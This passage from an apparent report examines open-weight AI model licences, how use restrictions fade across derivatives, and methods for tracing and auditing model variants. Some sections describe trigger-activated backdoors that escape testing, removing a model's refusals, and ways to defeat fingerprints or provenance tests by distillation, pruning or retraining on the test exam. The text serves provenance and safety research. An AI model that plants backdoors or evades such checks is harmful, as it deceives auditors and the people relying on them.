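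The ruling applies less clearly to use restrictions. A later case, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), requires an infringement claim to show a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or distribute. OpenRAIL's duty to pass on the restrictions with each copy has such a link. A ban on using a model for fraud may not, since copyright doesn't include a right to control fraud. The owner might then have an infringement claim against a distributor who dropped the restrictions, but only a contract claim against someone who used the model for fraud.

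Permissive licences don't restrict harmful use, so the owner can't sue over it as a breach of the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 also leaves no room to add a restriction through a separate policy, because it grants broad rights and lists all its conditions on redistribution. A modifier who left out the required notices would have breached the licence, but could restore them and continue distributing the same harmful model.

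Most popular models are in this position. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. But the models have permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, and neither the licences nor the model cards (the documentation pages that accompany the weights) mention the policy. A user accused of breaking the policy could reply that they had no notice of it and that Apache 2.0 had already given them permission.

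### Cursor and Rakuten

In March 2026, two disputes arose over well-known companies that had allegedly used someone else's model without credit. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without mentioning that it was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found the model's identifier within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine.

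Kimi K2.5's licence has an attribution clause like the one in Kimi K2's. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Cursor's revenue exceeded the clause's threshold and that its interface didn't mention Kimi. Moonshot initially raised the possibility of a licence violation, but its official account then congratulated Cursor. The post, reproduced by Willison (2026), said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor also confirmed the model's origin. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that a Cursor vice president said only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model.

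Moonshot's post didn't mention the attribution clause, so it is unclear whether the partnership waived it or Moonshot chose not to enforce it. An owner can agree on private terms with one company that differ from the public licence, and could waive a safety term this way. Outsiders who noticed a breach couldn't normally enforce the term themselves, and the owner might have commercial reasons not to.

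The other dispute concerned Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese technology company Rakuten released on 17 March under Apache 2.0, as part of a project that Japan's economy ministry promoted. Rakuten described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that developers had found "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, along with dimensions that exactly matched those of DeepSeek V3. It also reported that Rakuten had deleted DeepSeek's MIT licence and added a NOTICE file, which led to accusations of "license laundering". Kocpc is a weaker source than those on Cursor, and a matching configuration shows a shared design but does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights.

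If Rakuten did start from them, its duties would depend on the version. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) covers the version released in March 2025. Rakuten could license its own changes to that version under Apache 2.0 but would have to keep DeepSeek's MIT notice. The original V3 of December 2024 had DeepSeek's own licence, which included use restrictions. Deleting those restrictions would be more serious than deleting the MIT notice, because users would see a plain Apache licence and conclude that no uses were forbidden.

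In both cases the alleged breach concerned attribution or licence notices, and the company could have corrected it by adding a name or a file. Doing so would help people trace the model but wouldn't change what it could do.

### Defendants and remedies

Cursor and Rakuten are also easy to find and have reputations to protect. Someone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result under a false name, from a country where the owner can't realistically sue. Chae and colleagues add that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor how people use those models, unlike developers who keep their models on their own servers.

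Even if the owner finds the right person, a court order against one uploader doesn't delete the copies that others have made. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. Damages are also hard to award, because it is difficult to calculate what a developer loses when someone misuses a free model. Jacobsen won his appeal but still failed to get a preliminary injunction, because the trial court found no evidence of actual harm. A company with a closed model can cut off a user without going to court. In 2024 OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

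AI companies also have reasons not to sue. Many train on material from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so a ruling that enforced online terms strictly could be used against them. If a company sued and lost, everyone would know that its own terms were unenforceable. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies would enforce terms against competitors long before they enforced terms on responsible use.

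Public authorities can act without relying on the licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The claim was under California's unfair competition law, so it didn't depend on who owned the weights or whether the operators had accepted any licence terms.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of certain generative AI systems to include a licence term that obliges licensees to keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. The provider's duty to revoke is hard to reconcile with Apache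 2.0, which a provider can't revoke.

### Spreading safety duties as copyleft does

In free software, copyleft keeps licence terms attached to code however many times people copy it. In *A Viral License for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Kozak propose using the same mechanism for safety duties. AI research builds on shared code and models, almost all of it under permissive licences. They argue that if most of it instead had a licence requiring safety practices, the first AGI system would be more likely to follow those practices.

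Their central clause would require anyone who builds on the code or models to publish the results under the same or stricter terms. They also suggest several possible duties:

- submit to an outside audit
- show a new model to an independent safety researcher before release, or give the community a week's warning
- follow a fixed list of practices, such as having people attack the system to find its faults
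- stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead, a commitment borrowed from OpenAI's charter

Because many safety measures don't exist yet, a further clause could bind everyone to the latest version of the licence. A committee of respected people in AI safety and policy could decide who had broken the terms, with the courts as a last resort.

One commenter objected that large companies avoid GPL software and would write their own replacement for anything under a viral safety licence. Vendrov replied that the GPL threatens a company's whole proprietary business, while most of the proposed safety clauses would add only a small cost. He conceded that the latest-version clause might be as alarming as the GPL, because it would give a third party control over the company's future. The commenter accepted much of this and added that even an unenforceable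 licence would put a reminder about safety at the top of every project.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a lawyer to say whether their employer was obeying them. This seems the harder objection. It is usually easy to check whether a company has offered its source code, but whether it has tested a model adequately is a matter of judgement. Vendrov and Kozak respond by keeping the principles separate from specific, enforceable clauses. That works for a requirement to give a week's warning, but less well for a requirement to carry out an audit when there is no agreed standard for one.

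The proposal also depends on copyright, so if Henderson and Lemley are right, its terms could bind each new recipient of the code but not of the weights. The GPL's duty to share source begins when someone distributes a copy, and a laboratory could build an AGI system and never distribute it. A safety licence would therefore need duties that begin when someone modifies the code, which copyright also lets an owner control.

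Responsible AI licences (RAILs), which include OpenRAIL, already apply a narrower version of the idea, passing on bans on harmful uses but no duty to audit. Each distributor must include the bans in its agreement with the next user. This creates a chain of contracts that could bind each recipient even if copyright doesn't cover the weights, but the chain breaks as soon as one person passes the files on without the terms.

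Chae and colleagues want to build on this approach by rewriting Apache 2.0 for models. Their licence would include an acceptable use policy, which would avoid the conflict in Qwen's terms. It would also state what people may do with outputs, including whether they may use them for distillation. To make use policies less vague, they propose standard templates. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical of such terms overall, but they mention as an advantage that a private licence could forbid some hate speech and disinformation even where the First Amendment limits what US lawmakers can do about it.

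The usual objection is that people with bad intentions will ignore the licence. *Why we can't open-source a solution to A.I.'s ethical issues* (Hvilshøj, 2023) argues that someone undeterred by human rights law is unlikely to be deterred by a licence, and that no licensor could monitor every use of its code. Hvilshøj would leave the task to government regulation. Vendrov and Kozak admit that lawsuits wouldn't deter states, and they list as an open question whether licences would restrain only friendly actors. But their main target is the company that builds the first AGI system, which would probably employ lawyers and have assets to lose.

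Chae and colleagues reply that a licence can have some effect without a lawsuit. Developers could make people acknowledge the terms before downloading, users could report violations, and hosting sites could remove offending models. The acknowledgement would also strengthen a contract claim against anyone who used the official download. They say it is still an open question how to measure whether such steps reduce misuse.

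Use restrictions also conflict with open-source principles. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans particular uses can't qualify as open source. Hvilshøj worries that such bans would damage the collaboration that makes open source productive. Chae and colleagues accept the conflict and conclude that models need a different kind of licence. They argue that clear limits would help researchers by reducing legal uncertainty. That benefit depends on how well the limits are drafted, and Henderson and Lemley warn that broad limits, such as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis, could also do harm.

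### Rewriting code to escape its licence

Copyleft has always relied on rewriting being expensive. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so a company could always avoid the GPL by writing its own program to do the same job. For a program like the Linux kernel, this would have taken skilled engineers years, and complying was cheaper. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that AI coding tools are removing this protection, starting with small libraries.

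His main example is chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. It was under the LGPL until March 2026, when its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to produce what he called a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" in about five working days. He said he wanted the library to qualify for Python's standard library. The new version was also 48 times faster. An analysis with JPlag, a tool that looks for copied code, reported less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions.

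Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, objected. To avoid infringement, programmers sometimes use a "clean room", in which the people writing the new code have never seen the old. Blanchard had maintained the old code for over a decade, so Pilgrim argued that Blanchard couldn't claim to have worked that way. When Hatta wrote, nobody had taken the matter to court, and whether the new chardet is legally a derivative of the old one remained unresolved. Low overlap helps Blanchard, but a court can also find infringement in structural similarities that aren't word for word.

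For a safety copyleft, the cost matters as much as the legal answer. A company that disliked an agent program's audit duty could have an AI agent write a replacement, and the program's owner would have to fund a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome to challenge it. Large and complex systems would be harder to replace this way, at least for now. Hatta concludes that governance of advanced AI should rely on reproducible builds, which let outsiders check how a system was made, rather than on share-alike terms.

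Weights have no source text for an agent to rewrite, but a company can escape a model's licence in a similar way through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. OpenRAIL's definition of derivatives is meant to cover such models. But a company that collected the outputs from someone else's public dataset may never have agreed to the licence, and the original model's developer probably has no copyright in the outputs either.

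## Tracing a variant back to its source

An owner can't enforce a licence against a variant without knowing that the variant came from the licensed model. Safety researchers need the same knowledge, because when they find a dangerous fault in a popular model, they have to work out which other models inherited it. The quickest way to find out is to read what the uploaders wrote. If they wrote nothing, or lied, someone has to examine the models themselves.

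### What the records contain

A model's Hugging Face page can hold clues to its ancestry. The uploader may name a parent in a "base model" field, add tags such as "merge", choose a licence label, include a licence file, and describe the training in the model card. To trace a variant, an investigator goes from each model's page to its parent's page until one names no parent. At each step, or hop, the investigator compares the licence label with the licence file and with the parent's terms, to see where someone dropped or changed a restriction.

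Uploaders fill in most of this by hand. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the base model field is optional and that nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training data. For most models, then, an investigator can't trace the source beyond the model's own page.

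### How quickly restrictions vanish from the records

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed these records across the whole site. They collected 2,142,823 public model repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between parent models and their derivatives. The links came from metadata, the text of model cards, and naming conventions such as the suffix "GGUF" on compressed copies. On a sample of 417 repositories judged by GPT-5, the parent links had about 94% precision and recall. A rule-based program then searched the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use. It matched the team's separate labels on 189 of 200 licences.

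The team started from 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no recorded parent, and examined their 133,812 descendants up to ten hops away. They measured two things that are easy to confuse.

*Retention* is the share of descendants whose public records still show a use restriction. It falls with a fitted half-life of 1.31 hops. If the curve starts at 1, the share left after h hops is 2^(−h/1.31), or about 0.59 after one hop, 0.35 after two and 0.20 after three. These values are fitted rather than counted, but the fit is close (R² of 0.98).

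The *auditable share* is the proportion of descendants whose records show which licence terms apply, whether or not those terms include a restriction. A model isn't counted if its own licence is missing or unrecognised, if an ancestor's is missing, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms and the records don't resolve the conflict. The share doesn't fall smoothly, so it has no half-life. It was 0.38 after one hop, sometimes above 0.5 between the second and fourth hops, 0.26 after six and 0.09 after seven.

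A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If someone fine-tunes an OpenRAIL model and labels the result MIT, the restriction is gone from the new model's page, but the model still counts as auditable because the contradiction is visible in the records. A merge that repeats one parent's restrictions and has another parent with no stated licence has kept the restrictions, but nobody can tell its full terms from public records.

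Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first hop at which the auditable share is 0.20 or less, which is the seventh. Raising the threshold to 0.30 shortens the horizon to six hops, and raising it to 0.40 shortens it to one. The one-hop result probably matters more in practice, because most descendants are within a few hops of the original and 62% of the direct ones cannot be audited.

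Merges lose licence restrictions slightly more often when only some of their parents are restricted. Makers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merges that combined restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of merges in which all the parents with known terms were restricted. The difference remained after statistical adjustment, but the two groups still differed in age, which could explain part of it.

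#### The comparison with Python packages

To find out whether licence terms get lost this way in all open ecosystems, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main index of Python packages. They scored each package's licence from 1 for strong copyleft to 0 for permissive, and followed the packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on a GPL-licensed package. The average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth.

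The first drop is about as steep as the one for models, but after four hops the packages still averaged 0.30, while the fitted retention curve for models is down to 0.12. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of link is recorded. A Python package has a machine-readable list of dependencies, which the installer needs, whereas a fine-tuned model runs just as well if nobody names its parent.

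That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the package figures measure how strict licences are, while the model figures measure whether any restriction is visible. Depending on a package is also different from altering a copy of it, so a permissively licensed package that calls a GPL one hasn't necessarily dropped any licence restrictions.

#### Simulated remedies

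Xu and colleagues also simulated ways a hosting site could handle missing licences. In two designs, the site applies terms from the model's ancestors, using either the strictest terms among them or only the terms they all share. In a third design, every model must have a declared licence. The site still uses the ancestors' terms where it can, but assigns restrictive terms by default if the ancestors have no usable ones.

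| Share of missing licences the site acts on | Average horizon, strictest terms inherited | Average horizon, mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 hops | 7.3 hops |
| 50% | 7.0 hops | 8.5 hops |
| 75% | 8.5 hops | 19.8 hops |
| 100% | over 30 hops | over 30 hops |

Inheritance has little effect until enforcement is almost complete, because many chains have no ancestor with stated terms to inherit. A single unresolved model also leaves the terms of every model below it uncertain. Mandatory declaration takes effect at lower levels of enforcement because it also resolves the chains that have nothing to inherit. The 75% results vary widely between runs, depending on which models the site happens to fix. For mandatory declaration, they range from 8 to more than 30 hops.

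The default makes mandatory declaration look better than it is. The simulation counts a model as auditable once it has definite terms, even if the site added a restriction that no owner chose, so investigators would sometimes get a clear but wrong answer.

The study also covers only one site at one moment, so it can't show whether the records are improving. Its links come largely from what uploaders disclosed, so variants whose makers hid the parent are missing from the chain, and the real loss is probably larger. It measures only whether a restriction is visible, not whether it still binds anyone.

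### Labels without licences

A model can also be labelled as free to use under MIT or Apache 2.0 but lack the licence text and notices those licences require. Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing". People who pass the model on can't include these documents if the original upload never had them.

One study audited 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application on GitHub that uses the model. It took models with at least one "like" on Hugging Face, followed their declared base models and datasets, and searched GitHub for the models' names. It then parsed the Python code to confirm that the code loaded the model. The check on licence documents covered the 28,724 chains in which all three parts had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, and scanned the files for at least 90% of the licence text and for a copyright notice.

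Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models had the licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Among datasets, 3.5% had the text and 2.3% had both. The GitHub applications did far better, at 91.9% and 74.2%. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists, with both documents present in only 7 of the 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that site design explains much of the gap, since GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, while on Hugging Face the licence is a field on the model card.

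The audit then checked whether downstream models and applications kept the copyright notices of the few datasets and models that had complete documents. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (27.6%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%).

That last figure needs some care because code that loads a model by name usually fetches it from Hugging Face at runtime, so the application's repository may contain no copy of the weights and may owe no notice. Investigators can also read the model's name in that code, which is how the audit found it. Missing documents matter more when one model is derived from another, because the new weights file replaces the old one and doesn't have to name the parent. The audit also covers only chains documented well enough to trace, and less documented models could be better or worse.

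### Comparing weights

When the records don't identify a variant's source, an investigator who has both model files can compare their weights. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated values even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B with the original and found a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

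Their tool reads sampled blocks from a model's files and compares them with samples from 37 base models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The process takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. They tested it on 15 models whose publishers had documented their parentage, and it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find. It made no false match in 107 comparisons, but with so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

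*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents stricter, statistical tests. They assume that two models began from separate random weights and give a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if that were true. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every pair that wasn't independent, including pairs in which a model had undergone a great deal of further training.

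Tracing a variant to its source risks false accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, people argued over the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure. Even then, no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool therefore prints the scores of unrelated models beside each result and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak.

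Ordinary fine-tuning rarely hides a parent from these methods. *SELF* (2025) tested fine-tuning Llama 2 specifically to escape detection, and the model's performance fell badly before its fingerprint changed much. But according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), extensive further training can alter the weights enough to defeat some comparisons, as can structured pruning, which cuts whole rows or columns out of the model. Someone can also reorder a model's internal units without changing its behaviour, which scrambles a position-by-position comparison. Some measures are immune to reordering, and *Independence Tests* includes one designed to withstand changes of this kind, though it doesn't give exact p-values.

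#### Working out what went into a merge

Merging is mostly arithmetic, so an investigator can partly undo it. Let x₀ be the weights of a base model, x₁ and x₂ two fine-tunes of it, and y a merge of the two. The aim is to find the shares of x₁ and x₂ that best reproduce y. Fitting them directly fails because x₁ and x₂ are almost identical, with a cosine above 0.99. Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares to add up to one, which lets them subtract the base from everything:

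y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀)

The remainder is the change each fine-tune made. Separate training runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can now separate the fine-tunes. It recovered their shares to within 0.011 on a merge with a published recipe.

The method works only if the candidates include the true parents, and it can mistake an ordinary fine-tune for a merge. To guard against that mistake, the tool scores how much a second parent improves the fit over the best single parent, and it reports a merge only if the score is 0.30 or higher. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4, and a plain fine-tune related to one of the candidates scores about 0.25. The last two scores are close, so further training after a merge could well hide it.

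*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports an earlier test on image models in which the parents of every merge were also identified correctly, even after further fine-tuning, though there were only three candidate base models.

#### Which model came first

Similarity between models A and B doesn't show which came from the other. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing both with a third model from the same family. The changes from a parent to two separate fine-tunes point in unrelated directions, but the changes from one fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune partly coincide, because both involve undoing the same training. If the two fine-tunes differ from the parent by equally large and completely unrelated changes, the cosine is 0 when measured from the parent and 1/√2, or about 0.71, when measured from either fine-tune. The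 model with the lower value is the likely parent.

In a test on 176 language models from 16 families, this method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs. It was less reliable at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hugging Face's records, so any errors by uploaders would affect the scores.

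No comparison of weights can detect distillation if the student started from weights of its own.

### Comparing behaviour

An investigator who can reach a model only as an online service can still compare its answers with those of a suspected parent model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the same random snippets of text and count how often they predict the same next token (a word or part of one). They then compare the investigated model with a set of unrelated control models in the same way. They count it as a match if the model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

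Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true matches. It can go wrong when separately trained models learned from similar data, or when heavy fine-tuning has changed a descendant's answers.

The format of the questions matters a great deal. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) tested this method and three others on 770 pairs of models under conditions closer to real use, where many of the original models received plain text while the suspects received questions in a chat format. With the threshold set to allow 1% false matches, the method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4% of the related pairs. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6%.

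Zhang and colleagues' own method is to ask models multiple-choice questions and look for shared mistakes, much as textual scholars use inherited variants to work out which manuscript was copied from which. They select 40 questions from a pool of 3,000 exam questions. The original model gives the same wrong answer to each of the 40 whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom gives that answer. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40, while an unrelated model did so for 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

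This method found 87.8% of related pairs among fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies and distilled models, at a false-match rate of 1%. Unlike comparing weights, it might detect distillation, because a distilled model may reproduce its teacher's mistakes.

A 1% rate of false matches is still too high for searching a large site. Suppose an investigator screens 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from the one in question. The test would find about 88 of them, along with 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the matches would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say their scores should not be the sole basis for attributing a model or enforcing a licence. Both teams also assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the test. An owner who knew which public exam the questions came from could try to evade it by retraining the model on that exam.

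### Fingerprints placed before release

A developer can make variants of a model easier to trace by hiding a fingerprint in the model before publishing it. The developer usually trains the model to give a particular reply to a secret query, and can later test suspected variants with that query. Only people who know the query can use this method, and it doesn't work on models released without a fingerprint.

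Researchers often report a fingerprint's success rate, which *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) defines as the share of five independent detection attempts that succeed. A fingerprint that scores below 100% in some setting isn't dependable there.

Published results conflict on which fingerprints last. *DNF* (2026) and *KinGuard* (2026) both tested an older method called Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses rare strings of characters as the secret query. Both also tested a fingerprint that uses hashes to assign secret replies to ordinary-looking questions. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tested a newer method, SIMPRINT, which stores a message with an error-correcting code so that it remains readable after some damage.

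| Fingerprint | After fine-tuning | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% success in *DNF*; unreliable in *KinGuard* | Robust in *DNF*; soon erased in *KinGuard* |
| Hash-based | Erased in both | Largely gone at a merging weight of 0.5 or 0.6 in *DNF*; soon erased in *KinGuard* |
| KinGuard | Better than its rivals in its own test | Near 100% |
| SIMPRINT | At least 99% of the message intact after training on one instruction dataset | 100% when the marked model supplied 40% of the merge; weaker when it supplied very little |

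The tests used different models and training data, which may explain the disagreement over Instructional Fingerprinting. The inventors of each new method also designed the tests that compared it with older ones. Larger, independent comparisons would be more convincing. LeafBench, the benchmark used in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), includes fine-tunes, merges and distilled models, but it has only 149 models, while the site that hosts them has millions.

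Distillation erases most planted fingerprints, because the ordinary answers used to train the student model don't involve the secret query. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a method called PROSE that ties the fingerprint to a whole subject, such as school mathematics problems. In the paper's test, the student was trained on 1,000 of the teacher model's answers, and the fingerprint carried over when 50 of them were on the chosen subject. Five other methods failed in every distillation test. PROSE would presumably fail too if the distiller happened to avoid the subject.

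All of these marks belong to the model. A developer can also mark a model's outputs, for instance with an invisible pattern in its images or text, or with a label in the file's metadata. An output mark helps people identify what made a fake photograph, but not which model a file of weights descends from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats the two separately and classes output marks among the external safeguards that a user of an open-weight model can trivially disable. It says that people can also get around marks in the weights with some effort, but compares these marks to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though careful criminals wear gloves.

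### Filling the gaps and keeping a registry

Software can also fill in missing records by prediction. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, trained classifiers on 317,133 language models, using their tags and the setting names in their configuration files. The same kind of file revealed the likely origin of Rakuten's model. The classifiers identified a model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its intended task with 91.3%. Using them to fill in missing licences raised the number of licence chains the team could follow from 60,965 to 131,356.

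A guessed licence is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't grant anyone permission. It predicts what the uploader would probably have written. The classifiers always produce an answer, even for a model unlike any they have seen. They also rely on known parent links, so they can suggest that a model is a merge without finding its hidden parents.

Xu and colleagues want hosting sites to keep derivation registries, which would record each model's parents and inherited restrictions regardless of what later uploaders disclosed. They also suggest embedding licence information in the weights and using cryptographic signatures to certify each step, though they say such mechanisms are still at an early stage.

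A registry that relied on uploaders to name the parent would have the same gaps as current records. The site could fill some of them by comparing weights at upload, and Bin Adil and Aamir's two-minute scan suggests this would take little time. The comparison would work best for well-known base models. To trace every step from a base model to a variant, the site would have to keep samples of all the variants in between, and it would still miss distilled models. The AI Security Institute thinks the main barrier to adopting such methods is building them into the sites that distribute models.

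### The invented case

The third person in the invented case merged the modifier's variant with a model under a use-restricted licence. Suppose the restricted model was also a fine-tune of the laboratory's original, since merges usually combine models with a common base. The records may contain almost no information about this, because the modifier left the licence field empty and the third person may not have named either parent.

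An investigator with the merged file could compare it with the laboratory's original and show, with little doubt, that the two are related. With copies of both the variant and the restricted model, the investigator could also estimate how much of each went into the merged file. If the third person had mixed 60% of the variant with 40% of the restricted model, the estimates should be close to those shares. That would be strong evidence that the list of forbidden uses should have accompanied the upload.

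If the modifier has since deleted the variant, the fit could still detect the restricted parent, but it would attribute the variant's share to the laboratory's original and leave the variant's own changes unexplained. Other people may also have removed the refusals from the same model using much the same training data. The resulting variants could be too similar for the fit to identify which one went into the merge.

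The company selling access keeps its model file private, so an investigator would have to compare answers. A match would suggest that the service runs some relative of the laboratory's model, but would not show that it runs this particular merge. If the laboratory had planted a fingerprint that survived both the fine-tuning and the merging, the secret query might reveal it through the service. But everyone who downloaded the laboratory's model received the same fingerprint, so it would not identify whose copy was used.

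An investigator can't identify the third person from the weights either. Anyone who merged the same parents with the same recipe would get the same weights, and anyone can download the merged file and upload an exact copy from another account. The investigator would need other evidence, such as the hosting site's login records, and even those may lead only to a false name.

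## Auditing a release and the versions made from it

Even when an investigator knows which model a variant came from, a safety test of the parent often can't replace a test of the variant, because whoever modified the model may have changed what the test measured. An auditor of an open-weight model has to allow for versions that other people will make later, but gets much closer access to the model than outsiders usually get to a closed one.

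### What the weights let an auditor do

An outsider who audits a hosted service can usually only send it questions and read the answers, and the company may change the model between questions. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that researchers often can't verify which version they are testing, whether customers get the same one, or whether it behaves differently outside a test. Some laboratories give evaluators credits worth 1,000 dollars or more, but may still monitor what the evaluators do and can cut off their access.

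An auditor who has downloaded a model's weights can keep testing the same version, because the files don't change. The auditor can also publish a hash of each file, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does. Other people can then confirm that they have the same model and repeat the tests years later without asking the developer.

With the weights, an auditor can also record the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, alter some of them, and see how the answer changes. They can also train the model further to find out what someone modifying it could turn it into. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026), the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model close to the best then available.

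### What the weights leave out

Weights contain no readable record of the training that produced them, so an auditor can't look up which documents the model learned from, how the developer filtered them, or which answers the developer rewarded. If a developer claims to have removed hazardous biology from the training data, the auditor can test whether the model is bad at hazardous biology but can't confirm the reason. Tan and colleagues call this "phenomenological auditing", meaning that outsiders can observe what a model does but can't verify the developer's explanation for it.

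Hidden behaviour is even harder to audit. Someone can train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Tests that lack the trigger won't reveal this backdoor. Some developers plant harmless backdoors of this kind, called fingerprints, to trace their models. Casper and colleagues warn that many people in several countries often handle the same open-weight model, and any of them could add a backdoor.

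Publishing the training code and data would help, but Hatta points out that an outsider would still have to take the developer's word that this code and data produced these weights.

### Whether openness brings scrutiny

Supporters of open models often argue that public attention makes up for such gaps. The argument comes from open-source software, where a well-known slogan is "many eyes make all bugs shallow". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has gone further and claimed that open models may be safer than closed ones. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in the Lawfare article *Open-Access AI*, compare open models with open-source software and find that the argument applies only partly to open models.

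They agree that anyone can attack an open model to look for faults and publish the results, whereas the developer of a closed model chooses its testers and may keep their findings private. But in open-source software, people who find a fault can often work out its cause and repair it. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the code responsible, write a fix, and send it to the maintainers. The chipmakers Intel and AMD regularly contribute code this way.

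Tracing a fault in a model to its cause is much harder. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text, but outsiders who can't see that text can only guess. They can adjust their own copies of the model, but faults that come from its design or training data are left for the original developer to fix. The slogan therefore applies better to an agent program, whose code people can read, than to the weights the program runs.

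Chae and colleagues also found essentially no relationship between downloads and the amount of safety and governance language in the documentation of their 500 popular models (R² below 0.01). The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Meta's and Google's models tended to have more of this language, and Alibaba's Qwen models less.

### Model cards as safety records

This documentation is mostly the model card. Chae and colleagues found a card for 99.6% of the models and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. In a keyword search, they found that 288 models' cards mentioned information security, 256 mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and 183 mentioned harmful bias. A card can mention a subject without reporting a test, so these figures overstate how many developers reported one.

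Many model cards contain only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". They omit which tests the developer ran, what went wrong, and under what conditions the safeguards failed, so an auditor can't repeat the tests. Developers also rarely disclose in the cards that they used another model's outputs as training data. Any faults in that other model could reappear in the new one, and the usual lineage records wouldn't show why.

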